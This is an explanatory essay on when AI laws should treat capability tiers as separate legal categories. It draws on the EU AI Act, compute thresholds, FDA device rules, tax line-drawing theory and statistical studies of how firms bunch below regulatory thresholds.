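# When regulation should treat AI capability tiers as separate legal categories

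## What a legal category does, and how AI laws sort AI systems

A legal category is a class of things to which a law attaches its own set of duties. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) sort AI systems into such categories. The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024 and amended in 2026, bans some uses of AI, puts heavy duties on others, and has a separate tier for the most capable models. Other laws sort by the size of the developer. Every boundary between categories takes resources to define and enforce, and it gives firms a reason to design their products to fall under the lighter duties.

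Blood-pressure wristbands show how such a line works in practice. Two firms have made bands that estimate the wearer's blood pressure without an inflatable cuff. The Hilo band, from the Swiss company Aktiia, takes up to 50 readings a day with a light-based sensor, according to Harvard Health's *The future of blood pressure monitoring*. Aktiia sought clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The agency granted it through the 510(k) procedure, in which a maker must notify the FDA before selling a device, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA clears over-the-counter, cuffless blood pressure monitor with the Hilo bracelet*. The fitness company WHOOP gave its customers a daily estimate of the same two figures, systolic and diastolic pressure, through a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. It did not seek clearance because it considered this a wellness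 feature, not a medical device.

The FDA rejected that view in a July 2025 warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025). It reasoned that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the feature was a medical device regardless of its disclaimers. Selling the feature without clearance was itself the violation, so the FDA did not have to show that any reading was wrong. The violation exposed WHOOP to seizure, injunction and fines.

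In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on which products count as wellness products rather than medical devices. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a non-invasive product may now report blood pressure and still count as a wellness product if its maker intends it strictly for wellness. For example, a product that shows blood pressure next to sleep and pulse, and names no disease, can qualify. WHOOP changed its product and labelling, and in June 2026 the FDA closed the case with a letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), in which it said it does not intend to enforce the device requirements against the modified version.

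So one band went through review before sale and the other did not have to, though both give the wearer an estimate of blood pressure. They differ largely in what their makers say the number is for, and that difference may not be enough. The FDA's own warning letter describes how a person with hypertension who sees a falsely low figure may put off treatment, which could lead to stroke or heart failure. It also mentions evidence that people were using WHOOP's feature to monitor their hypertension. A defender of the new line could answer that fewer patients will rely on a product that makes no medical claim. That may be right, but the label alone can't show how people will behave.

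### The vocabulary of line-drawing

A legal category determines who must register, test, report, obtain approval or pay, usually before anyone has proved harm. Some categories are meant to spare people a burden. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, gives the example of US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue, which are exempt from record-keeping duties under federal labour law. Other categories focus a regulator's attention. For example, banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve.

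Licensing rules for mopeds and motorcycles illustrate several terms common in this subject. Legislators who require one licence for every two-wheeler with an engine are *lumping*, or putting different things under the same duties. If they require a full motorcycle licence only for bigger machines, they are *splitting*, or giving different things different duties. To split, they usually need a *threshold*, a measured value at which a thing passes from one legal category to another. For mopeds, many countries use an engine size of 50 cubic centimetres. Engine size is a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for the risk of an unskilled rider on a fast machine.

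The proxy can overstate or understate the risk. Riding a worn-out 60 cc scooter that barely reaches 40 km/h still requires the full licence, which is *over-inclusion*, a rule covering a harmless case. Riding a tuned 49 cc machine that reaches 90 km/h does not, which is *under-inclusion*, a rule missing a harmful case. A dealer who sells a fast machine with a restrictor that the buyer can unscrew in ten minutes is *boundary-gaming*, which means changing a product, its description or its measurement to get it into a lighter category without a matching reduction in risk.

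Legislators cannot get rid of these errors by using a single category, because one licence for everything burdens either the moped rider too much or the motorcyclist too little. Moving the threshold doesn't help much by itself, since a lower one covers more dangerous machines but also more harmless ones. Only a better proxy reduces both errors at once. The underlying problem, according to Bommasani and colleagues, is that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set discrete boundaries.

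Legal lines also differ in how authorities check them. The FDA's 2026 guidance excludes even minimally invasive products from its wellness policy, as Covington explains. An inspector can check invasiveness by looking at the product. To find out what a maker intends, the inspector has to read websites, articles and labels, as the FDA did with WHOOP, and the maker can quickly rewrite those.

Legal categories also differ in who can change them. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* separates low-risk software that merely encourages a healthy lifestyle, which Congress took out of the legal definition of a device, from other low-risk wellness products, which the FDA chooses not to pursue. Undoing the exclusion would take a new statute, but the FDA can end its policy on its own.

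### Models, systems and training compute

Unlike moped laws, AI laws can attach a duty to either of two things, the model or the system. For neural networks, which now dominate the field, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines the model as the trained parameters plus the architecture, meaning a very large set of numbers and the plan of calculation that uses them. The system is the model plus further components, including an interface that takes in inputs and gives back outputs. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT was a system that contained the model GPT-3.5. The AI Act draws the same distinction in one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), included in the collection *AI Act Documents*, under which a model needs additional components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

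The distinction between models and systems matters because different firms often make them, and the law has to assign each duty to one of those firms. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the chatbot application AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held them at fault rather than the maker of the underlying model because it found that components of the system had elicited the behaviour. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, and the service returned once its developer, OpenAI, had added disclosures. That remedy applied to the system, and the data may well have remained embedded in the model.

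Firms can use the distinction to defend themselves. Clearview AI, a US company that built a facial recognition system from as many as three billion images, argued that its recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database it searched. The company kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law. The case is therefore weak evidence that the definition affected the outcome, but it does show why a firm would want to argue over the definition.

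Sun and colleagues collected 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but only 43 of an AI model. They found that most of the definitions in regulations and standards derive from texts by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and that revisions to those texts added to the confusion over these terms. This matters to a firm that takes another company's model and trains it further, because the firm may or may not count as the maker of a new model.

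The most common threshold in AI law also comes from training. To train a model, a developer repeatedly runs examples through it, compares each output with the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the gap. Each addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and *training compute* is the number of these operations used to train the model. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its upper tier if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOPs. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 317 years to reach that figure, while ten thousand such chips working together without a pause would need just under twelve days. An American executive order, since rescinded, used 10^26, and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 combined that figure with a second test, a training cost of more than $100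 million.

Training compute appeals to legislators because developers can estimate it before training starts, fairly authoritative methods exist for counting it, and data centre operators can check the count. But it is only a rough guide to risk. Bommasani and colleagues object that it leaves out how a model spreads through the economy, and that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, illustrates how a proxy can go wrong with the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from raw text.

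### Four bases for sorting

AI laws, in force and proposed, sort by four things.

- The use: what people do with the system, such as screening job applicants or scoring exams.
- The model's training compute or capability: how much arithmetic went into it, or how well it performs on tests.
- The developer's size: revenue, head count or spending.
- The single named model: a regulator places one particular model in a category by decision, which lawyers call *designation*.

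One law can sort AI in more than one way. *AI Act* (2025), a research note from the European Parliament, describes the EU's Act as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks, by their capabilities. A recruitment tool that runs on a powerful language model can therefore fall under both sets of rules, with one set of duties for the maker of the tool and another for the maker of the model. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with some independence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, takes the view that the existing rules for models and systems already cover agents, because an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system by having an interface.

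When a law sorts AI systems by use, the same software can be banned in one setting and allowed in another. The AI Act prohibits software that infers emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, in workplaces and education, apart from medical and safety uses. A call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but may use it to track its customers' emotions, as the law firm CMS explains in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. The ban covers these settings because workers and students are on the weak side of an unequal relationship, a reason that Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* traces through the Act and the Commission's guidelines. Emotion recognition outside the ban still counts as high-risk. The rule is harder to apply when one system picks up both voices on a call. According to the Forum, the Commission's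 only guidance is that the firm should make sure it tracks no employees and has sufficient safeguards, which is hard for an inspector to check from outside.

Company size, by contrast, is easy to look up but only loosely tied to risk. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size for AI, because Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may count as fairly small by head count, while a huge firm in another industry that is only trying out AI would be covered. They would match the measure to the law's purpose. Exempting firms by size makes sense if the aim is to protect start-ups. Legislators worried about misuse of a dangerous ability should look at test results for that ability, and those worried about large-scale disruption should look at how many people depend on the model.

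Designation exists because any fixed measure will miss something. Under the AI Act, the regulator may consider signs other than compute, including test results and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert it to a risky model that the compute threshold has missed. A category can also be defined so that it moves as AI improves. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts as frontier AI any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. This definition never needs updating, but a model can drop out of the category without changing, because others improved. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that thresholds based on time have problems.

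### What the evidence has to settle

Different legal duties for two AI systems are justified only if the difference between the systems is large enough, an authority can check it, and it bears on harm that the extra duty could reduce. Two systems may differ greatly in price, design or fame and still call for the same treatment.

Whether an authority can check the difference depends on when the quantity can be known, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether anyone outside the firm can verify it, according to Bommasani and colleagues. A developer knows its training compute roughly in advance, its test results only once the model exists, and its number of users only after release. A duty about how to choose training data is useless if the developer learns only after release that it applied. On verification, Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York, where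 firms judged for themselves whether it covered them and very few concluded that it did.

Compute can be measured early and fairly easily, but it is a weak predictor of how people will use a model. Actual use is much more informative and only becomes known later. As a compromise, Bommasani and colleagues suggest using compute, if at all, as a simple first filter to pick out models for closer review.

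No single kind of evidence answers the question. Economic and legal models can identify the conditions under which a legal line does more good than harm, but not whether AI meets them. Statistical studies of firms near thresholds in other fields can measure *bunching*, an unusual number of firms or products just on the less regulated side of a line, but bunching alone does not show whether risk also fell. Regulators have years of experience drawing lines for automated vehicles and drones, including the long dispute over whether Tesla sells driver assistance or self-driving. These are only two cases, however, and cars and drones are easier to inspect than software.

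Evidence from AI itself is more directly relevant but much newer. Trials in which people sort real systems into the EU's categories show whether careful readers of the same rule reach the same answer. Measurements of models can test whether compute or test scores identify the risky ones. The text of a new law shows what legislators thought was workable, but there is little evidence of its effects until someone enforces it. Documented cases of avoidance prove that some firms game category boundaries, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because the firms that do it well are the least likely to be caught.

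## Economic and legal models of where to draw a line

A law on storing petrol at home can read "no more than 20 litres" or "no more than is reasonable". Lawyers call the first a *rule* and the second a *standard*. Legislators decide what a rule allows before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard allows afterwards, for example after a fire. *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), compares the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to write because someone has to settle the content in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use because each householder has to guess what a court will call reasonable and each court has to work it out.

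Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper depends on how many people or firms the law covers. Suppose a standard costs €100,000 to write, and each firm it covers adds €20,000 in legal advice and court time. A rule costs €1 million to write but adds only €6,000 per firm. With 50 firms the standard is cheaper, at €1.1 million against €1.3 million. With 100 firms the rule is cheaper, at €1.6 million against €2.1 million. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a rule costs more to write and less to use.

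Kaplow also argues that if people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard, whose content is decided only after they have acted.

### When extra precision pays

A common complaint about rules is that they are both over- and under-inclusive. A 20-litre limit, for example, ignores whether the owner has a fireproof cabinet. Kaplow answers that this complaint confuses whether the law gets its content before or after people act with how many distinctions it draws. Legislators can write a rule with separate limits for cabinets, sheds and cellars, and a court can apply a standard crudely. Much of the over-inclusion that people blame on rules comes from comparing a simple rule with a detailed standard.

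Kaplow (1995) later modelled the number of distinctions a rule makes directly, in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*. A finer rule controls behaviour better because it separates acts with different consequences. It is also harder for people to understand beforehand and for a court to apply afterwards, and some people will decide that it isn't worth learning. The model covers people's choices about whether to learn the rule, whether to act, and what to report to the authority that enforces it.

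A simplified version of the condition fits on one line. Added precision pays when

q × (g − c) > a + W/N

Here N is the number of firms under the rule, and q is the share of them that learn the finer version. Society gains g when a firm learns the finer version and acts on it, and c is the firm's cost of learning it. On the right, a is the authority's extra cost of applying the finer version to one firm, and W is the extra cost of writing it.

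The cost of writing a rule matters less as the number of firms grows, which favours detailed rules for common products and broad ones for rare products. A rule can still fail to justify its costs if too few firms learn it. If only a third do, the gain for each of those firms has to be about three times as large to cover the same costs of writing and applying the rule.

Firms are also more likely to check their legal status when the answer could save them money. A harmless firm will pay a lawyer €10,000 to confirm that it is exempt from a €50,000 duty. A dangerous firm has no such reason to find out that the duty applies to it, unless it expects a penalty for not knowing. New York's experience with letting firms decide whether a rule covers them fits this pattern. Firms therefore tend to claim exemptions themselves, but someone else has to identify those that owe an extra duty.

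### Putting the line where few close substitutes lie across it

That condition treats a firm's category as fixed once the firm knows it, but a firm can also change its product to move into a different category. Tax law has some of the best-developed thinking on this response, because taxpayers have long had a strong motive and good advisers. *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law* (Weisbach 1999) begins with an American dispute over what counts as a corporation.

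The United States taxes a corporation's profits twice, first in the company and again when shareholders receive them, but taxes a partnership's profits once. Until 1996 the Treasury distinguished the two largely by four factors it considered typical of corporations, including central management and unlimited life. A business with at least three of the four paid the corporate tax. Lawyers learned to arrange the factors to get the tax treatment they wanted. For example, a business lacked unlimited life if a member's death or bankruptcy would dissolve it, so members wrote that clause into their agreement and then promised one another not to let a dissolution happen. Limited liability companies gave their owners most of the advantages of a corporation while being taxed as partnerships.

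The "check-the-box" regulations of 1996 dropped the four factors. Roughly, a business now counts as a corporation if its shares trade on a public market, and otherwise counts as a partnership unless it ticks a box to be treated as a corporation. This line doesn't follow the ordinary meaning of "corporation", but Weisbach defends it because a company that needs publicly traded shares can't easily do without them, whereas any competent lawyer could get rid of unlimited life.

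Two products are close substitutes if buyers readily switch between them when one becomes more expensive, as many do with butter and margarine. If the government taxes only butter, shoppers switch to margarine, which they like less, and the government collects little. Economists use the term *deadweight loss* for the loss to buyers beyond the tax collected. Taxing both alike prevents most of the switching. Weisbach concludes that lawmakers should treat close substitutes alike, which means drawing the line where few of them fall on opposite sides.

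The usual method looks for the essential meaning of "corporation" or "debt". He calls this method platonic and rejects it for two reasons. The meaning of a word has no connection to what a tax system is supposed to achieve, and the words are least clear in borderline cases, which are the only ones that need a decision.

Price sensitivity limits how far similarity should determine a product's tax rate. If demand for a product collapses when its price rises, a high tax on it does a lot of damage, however similar it looks to something that already bears the tax. *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law* (Weisbach, 2000) formally models this problem for policymakers who can move the boundary between tax categories but cannot abolish the categories. With three products and only two tax rates, the product in the middle has to share a rate with one of its neighbours. It should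 normally go with its closest substitute, but policymakers should be slower to group it with the neighbour whose buyers react most strongly to price, because a wrong rate does more damage in that market.

Weisbach gives a numerical version of the corporate example, in which ten similar businesses would each owe $100 as corporations. Under the public-trading line, six count as corporations and one restructures to escape the tax, so the Treasury collects $500. Under the four-factor test, all ten count and four escape, so it collects $600. Those four spend $30, $60, $80 and $90 on escaping, but the last would have spent $80 under the public-trading line anyway. The four-factor test therefore adds $180 of burden to raise an extra $100, and Weisbach would keep it only if other taxes cost more than $1.80 for each dollar they raise.

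With different numbers, the same example shows that a line can be too hard to avoid. Suppose the one business that escapes the public-trading line must spend $99 to do it, while the four that escape the four-factor test spend $20 each. Avoidance then wastes $99 under the first line and $80 under the second, which also raises more money. Comparing the lines therefore requires knowing what each escape costs as well as how many businesses escape.

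Applying this last result to safety rules requires care. If a business avoids a $100 tax, someone still has the money, and society loses only the cost of the avoidance. If a dangerous product escapes a safety duty, society also suffers the harm that the duty would have prevented. Weisbach leaves out such harms by assuming that separate taxes, like those on pollution, deal with them. He also concentrates on what he calls meaningless distinctions, where lawmakers have no underlying purpose to guide where they draw the line, whereas a safety line does have a purpose.

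Easy escape from a regulatory line does no harm to safety, and may even help, if only harmless products can manage it. If dangerous products can also escape easily, the line fails to serve its purpose. Lines based on a maker's stated purpose, like the one between the blood-pressure wristbands, do badly on this test. A line at piercing the skin does better, since a maker that needs a needle to get its reading cannot easily drop the needle.

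Weisbach's discussion of a security called MIPS is relevant to whether to add a lighter middle category. MIPS is an almost perfect substitute for preferred stock, a kind of share, but tax advisers treat it as debt, so the issuing company can deduct the payments. Weisbach describes work by Mark Gergen and Paula Schmitz, who find that even if the corporate tax is a bad tax, whether this treatment is harmful depends on what MIPS replaces. Companies that issue it instead of ordinary debt lower their risk of bankruptcy and pay the same tax, while companies that issue it instead of shares raise that risk and pay less tax. Early data suggested that it mostly replaced shares. Weisbach thinks the question is still open, because companies may find other ways to swap shares for debt.

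A middle tier in safety law helps if it covers products that would otherwise have had no oversight, and does harm if it mainly covers products that would otherwise have carried the full duty. Legislators cannot tell which from the text of the tier, so they need to know how the products would have been regulated without it.

### Notches and gradual schedules

Even a well-placed line creates a *notch*, a threshold at which the whole burden changes at once. *Buenas notches*, by the tax economist Joel Slemrod (2013), gives the example of an American tax credit for retirement saving. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could get back 50% of up to $2,000 in deposits. With $30,001 they could get back only 20%, so the extra dollar could cost them $600.

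Some notches, like this one, depend on an amount, and others depend on a characteristic. Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, which led to a three-wheeled "motorcycle" with long benches at the back for up to eight passengers. Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks and soon had a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered rear seats. Slemrod argues that such products may serve people worse than an ordinary car would, and that they sell only because of where the tax law drew the line.

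A notch gives firms a large reward for small changes near the line and no reward for larger changes elsewhere. Suppose an authority scores systems for risk from 0 to 100 and imposes a €50,000 duty at 60. A firm whose system scores 60.1 saves €50,000 by lowering its score 0.2 points. A firm that lowers its score from 95 to 65 makes a real improvement but saves nothing. Under a gradual schedule of €1,000 per point, the first firm would save €200 and the second €30,000. The rewards would then match the improvements, provided the score tracks risk.

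The American Gas Guzzler Tax on inefficient cars shows how large the mismatch can become. The tax rises by about $800 on average at each step, such as when a car's rating drops from 18.5 to 18.4 miles per gallon. A carmaker with a rating of 18.4 has a strong reason to gain another tenth, but one with a rating of 18.0 has no reason to improve to 18.4. Slemrod and Sallee studied notched incentives like this in the United States and Canada. They calculated that carmakers received an average reward of $4,720 per mile per gallon, when the benefit to society was about $800. Carmakers' changes in response cost more than they were worth, and the net loss was five times the gain that a smooth incentive would have produced.

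Fox and Goldin (2020), in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, compare notches with gradual schedules on efficiency, complexity and ease of administration, and note that these sharp lines dominate tax law, especially where the classification depends on something other than income. One reason lawmakers keep using them is that some treatments do not come in degrees. Slemrod finds it hard to imagine a smooth transition from partnership to corporation, and a regulator cannot half-approve a product for sale. A gradual schedule also requires measuring every product accurately, because each product's burden depends on its exact score. With a single line, an inspector can quickly classify products far from it and concentrate on those close to it.

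Notches are also easy to notice, so they may influence people who ignore a schedule that changes by small amounts. Slemrod also cites Alan Blinder and Harvey Rosen's argument that a subsidy on every charitable gift mostly pays people for gifts they would have made anyway, whereas a grant that starts only above a certain sum pays fewer of them. A regulator could reason in the same way where safety improves in one large step, such as when a physical cut-off switch is fitted, because the jump in the law would then match a jump in the risk.

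Lawmakers can also reduce the jump in compliance costs at a legal line. Slemrod reports a result from work with Henrik Kleven that the more similar two goods are in their characteristics, the smaller the difference in their tax rates should be. *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, 2017) builds on this to show how to draw tax lines when firms design new products around them. A safety law could similarly replace one €50,000 step in compliance costs with two of €25,000. This would halve the reward for staying just under each line, but lawmakers would have to define and enforce a second boundary.

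### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of 100 AI systems, 90 have an expected harm (the probability-weighted average loss) of €20,000 each, and the other ten have an expected harm of €500,000 each. A safety duty costs €50,000 per system and prevents 80% of the harm. For each of the 90 ordinary systems, the duty prevents €16,000 of harm, a net loss of €34,000. For each of the ten risky systems, it prevents €400,000 of harm, a net gain of €350,000.

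Without the duty, the 100 systems cause €6.8 million of harm. Applying the duty to all of them prevents €5.44 million of it and costs €5 million, for a net benefit of €0.44 million. Applying it only to the ten risky systems, with no classification errors, prevents €4 million of harm and costs €0.5 million, for a net benefit of €3.5 million. The €3.06 million difference comes entirely from exempting the ninety ordinary systems.

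Sorting the systems also costs money. If testing and paperwork cost €10,000 per system, sorting all 100, including the ninety that turn out to be exempt, costs €1 million and reduces the benefit of splitting to €2.5 million. Splitting would still be better than lumping at any sorting cost below €30,600 per system. In the condition above, €30,600 is the average gain from precision, and €10,000 covers all the costs of learning, writing and applying the finer rule.

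If some of the risky firms can redesign their systems for €20,000 so that the systems test as ordinary but stay just as dangerous, each firm that does so saves €30,000. For each such firm, society loses €370,000, which is the €350,000 net gain from the duty plus the €20,000 spent on the redesign.

| Arrangement (amounts in € million) | Harm prevented | Cost of duty | Cost of sorting | Cost of redesign | Net benefit |
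|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumping: duty on all 100 | 5.44 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Perfect splitting, sorting free | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 3.50 |
| Splitting, sorting at €10,000 each | 4.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.50 |
| The same, five risky systems escape | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| The same, six risky systems escape | 1.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

Splitting is still slightly better than lumping if five dangerous systems escape, but lumping is better if six do. If seven escape, splitting leaves society €90,000 worse off than having no duty at all, because the authority still sorts 100 systems but catches only three dangerous ones.

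The example assumes that only some risky firms can carry out the redesign. If all ten could do it for €20,000, all ten would want to, because each would save €30,000. If it cost more than €50,000, none would. So a threshold remains useful when disguising a dangerous system costs more than complying with the duty. Regulators can either choose a measure that is expensive to fake or make compliance cheaper.

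If the redesigns actually lowered the risk, bunching would be a sign that the threshold was working. Suppose the €20,000 redesign halves the expected harm of a risky system. All ten firms escape the duty, but they prevent €2.5 million of harm for €200,000. After sorting costs, the net benefit is €1.3 million, well above that of lumping.

The choice of duty matters as much as the choice of line. Suppose a lighter duty costs €5,000 per system and prevents half the harm. Imposing it on all 100 systems prevents €3.4 million of harm for €0.5 million, a net benefit of €2.9 million. Adding the full duty for the ten risky systems raises the net benefit only slightly, to €2.95 million after sorting costs, and if even one risky system escapes the full duty, the combination does worse than the lighter duty alone. A legislator who has found a cheap duty that works fairly well on every system therefore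 has little to gain from a threshold, and the case for separate categories is strongest when effective duties are expensive.

### Uncertain harms, moral lines and the work left to courts

The model does not require certainty, although nobody knows the harm figures for a new kind of product this exactly, and such models can be criticised for hiding guesses behind arithmetic. With these figures, the duty is worth imposing on any system with at least a 9% chance of being risky. One in ten of the systems is risky, so imposing the duty on all of them comes out only slightly ahead of doing nothing. Mistakenly exempting a risky system costs €350,000, while mistakenly including an ordinary one costs €34,000, so a regulator in doubt should accept up to ten needless inclusions to avoid one miss.

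If the ordinary systems are twice as harmful as assumed, at €40,000 each, lumping nets €1.88 million and splitting still nets €2.5 million, but two escapes would reverse the ranking instead of six. In this example, the number of firms that can disguise a dangerous system matters at least as much as the harm estimates, and it is harder to know before the law takes effect. Where even rough probabilities are missing, a standard lets a court wait for evidence. The disadvantage is that some harms cannot be undone, and people must act in the meantime without knowing what the law will require.

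A deeper objection is that legal categories do more than manage costs. *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (Kennedy 1976) treats disputes over the form of law and disputes over its content as aspects of a single conflict, which it traces through 150 years of moral, economic and political argument. On this view, choosing between a firm rule and a flexible standard involves taking a moral position. Weisbach replies that, in his own field, it is hard to see how anyone's liberty depends on whether a security counts as debt. His reply is convincing for securities but much less so for software that monitors people at work, for example.

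Another of his replies, which applies more widely, is that a ban based on principle can still have a badly placed boundary. American tax law denies a deduction for bribes because of a moral judgement, not a calculation of costs. Everyone can recognise the central cases of bribery, but the moral judgement gives much less help with borderline ones. There, the cost of people changing their behaviour still has to be weighed against the moral aim.

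Fairness raises a similar difficulty, because a line puts nearly identical products under different duties, which looks arbitrary. Weisbach accepts this but denies that it helps decide where the line should go. If the law treats A and C differently and B lies between them, B will be treated differently from one of them wherever the line goes. Equal treatment is therefore a reason to remove the distinction or make it gradual.

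Models of this kind have more trouble accounting for who bears the harm, because they add up euros regardless of whose they are. Weisbach borrows Kaplow and Steven Shavell's argument that lawmakers should draw lines efficiently and leave redistribution to tax rates. He admits that this fails where the groups differ in something other than income, as men and women who earn the same do. The argument looks weaker still for safety, because changing tax rates cannot direct compensation to the person an exempt system injured. A legislator who cares about that person therefore has a reason, not captured in the table, to prefer over-inclusion.

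Categories also give people notice that rules apply to them. Someone who opens a bank expects banking rules without having read them, while someone whose product passes a numerical threshold may not know that it has. This is a good argument for using ordinary words in laws that apply to the general public. The argument is weaker for firms with lawyers, which do best with a figure they can measure in advance. Ordinary words also give poor notice in borderline cases. The four-factor test used familiar ideas about corporations and produced decades of litigation and of businesses disguising what they were, whereas anyone can look up whether a company's shares trade on an exchange.

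The remaining objection is that lawmakers could avoid the sorting cost by drawing no line. They could require every firm to take "care in proportion to the risk" and let the courts decide the few cases that go wrong. If five of the 100 systems end up in court at €60,000 each, sorting them there costs €300,000, compared with €1 million to sort all 100 in advance. Under such a standard, firms also can't avoid stricter rules by staying just below a threshold.

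The saving is smaller than it looks, because the other 95 firms still have to work out what a court would expect of them. If each of the 100 firms spends more than €7,000 on advice, the standard costs more than the line. Firms that guess wrong raise the total cost by taking expensive precautions on harmless systems or skipping them on dangerous ones. A court that rules after the event can order compensation but cannot prevent the injury. The standard is the better choice where such cases are rare, the harm is reversible, and the firms have enough money to pay for the harm they cause.

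Some arrangements fall between a fixed rule and a court. *Walking a Fine Line (2014)* lists four ways tax authorities draw lines: general rules, decisions on individual cases, private rulings and licensing. Its criteria for choosing between them are the ideal policy, the effect on taxpayers and the effect on the authority. Under a safety law, a firm unsure how it would be classified could ask for a private ruling before it launches, so the authority would sort only the doubtful cases. But dangerous firms that can pass as safe would have little reason to ask. Licensing avoids this problem by requiring every firm to apply, but it brings back the cost of sorting all 100.

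## Statistical studies of how firms respond to regulatory thresholds

How well a regulatory threshold works depends partly on how many firms change something to stay on the side with lighter rules. Economists have estimated that number for taxes, labour laws and fuel standards, where governments have records on thousands of firms or products near the threshold.

### The bunching method

Japan's fuel-economy standards let heavier cars burn more fuel, with targets that fall in steps as weight rises. Ito and Sallee (2014) studied two sets of these standards in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*. Under the older set, the target was 13 km per litre for a car just under 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car of 1,520 kg, so a carmaker could get the easier target by adding a few kilograms. Ito and Sallee used government data on all new cars sold from 2001 to 2013 to find out how many carmakers did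 this.

1. They sorted the models into weight bins 10 kg wide and counted the models in each bin.
2. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins at the thresholds. The curve estimates how many models each bin would hold if the target did not drop there.
3. They subtracted the curve from the actual count at each threshold. The difference is the excess.
4. The extra cars must have come from somewhere, so they raised the curve over the bins just below the threshold until the totals matched. The gap between the raised curve and the actual counts shows which weights the cars left, and so how much weight they gained.

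The curve predicted about 104 models at 1,520 kg for 2001 to 2008, but the data contain about 389. The 285 excess models had gained an average of 115 kg each.

When the government introduced new standards in 2009 with steps at different weights, the spikes moved to the new steps. This rules out most other explanations for a spike, such as a popular chassis at that weight. The method assumes that no car moves up more than one step, so it probably understates the weight added.

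Ito and Sallee estimate that, across the whole market, makers added weight to about 10% of models, by 110 kg on average. This is a real change to the cars, and it works against the purpose of the standards because heavier cars use more fuel. Heavier cars are also more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee put the safety cost at about $1 billion a year, or roughly 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars. This estimate is rough, partly because it treats 10% of models as 10% of sales.

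Even so, the spikes do not prove that the government should have set a single target for all cars. The curve shows what carmakers would have built under a flat standard, not what they would have built with no standard. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, the weight-based standard did better than a flat one when firms could not trade credits, because it spared heavy cars the most expensive improvements, though the added weight cancelled part of that gain. When firms could trade credits, the flat standard did better.

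### French firms with 49 employees

When French employers reach 50 employees, they take on many duties, including setting up a works council to represent staff, a health and safety committee, and a profit-sharing plan. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated the cost of these duties in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using the tax returns of French firms from 1995 to 2007.

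On a graph with logarithmic scales, the number of firms normally falls in a straight line as firm size increases. In the French tax data, the line has a bulge just below 50 employees and a dip just above. From about 59 employees, it continues at the same slope but at a lower level. Garicano and colleagues interpreted this lasting drop as a sign of a cost that grows with each worker, which they estimated as equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. Firms also seemed to stop growing just below the threshold. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47.

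"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" estimates that the duties French labor law places on firms with 50 or more employees cost France 3.4% of GDP if wages can fall only part of the way to offset them, and 1.3% if wages can fall freely. Workers lose most, and small firms gain because they can hire at lower wages. The estimate leaves out wider benefits, such as accidents prevented by the safety committees these firms must set up, so it can't show whether the duties are worth having.

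Unusually many French firms report 49 employees on their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted employees from payroll records instead, using the same definition as the tax form, and found no spike at 49.

The same employers report both headcounts. Payroll software produces the social security filing automatically, and firms face heavy fines for leaving people out of it. No tax depends on the headcount on the tax return, and a false figure there brings no tax penalty. The share of firms that understated their size on the tax return rose from about 50% to 70% once the payroll count reached exactly 50. Firms with 50 employees tended to leave out one person, firms with 51 tended to leave out two, and so on, which is hard to explain as careless counting.

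An under-reported headcount has legal consequences because it is often the only figure outsiders can see. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) explains that the legal headcount is measured in full-time equivalents over many months, and that staff don't have the contracts they would need to calculate it. A union looking for firms without a works council uses the published number. The share of firms with a council jumps from about 25% to 60% when declared size passes 49 employees, but hardly changes when actual size does.

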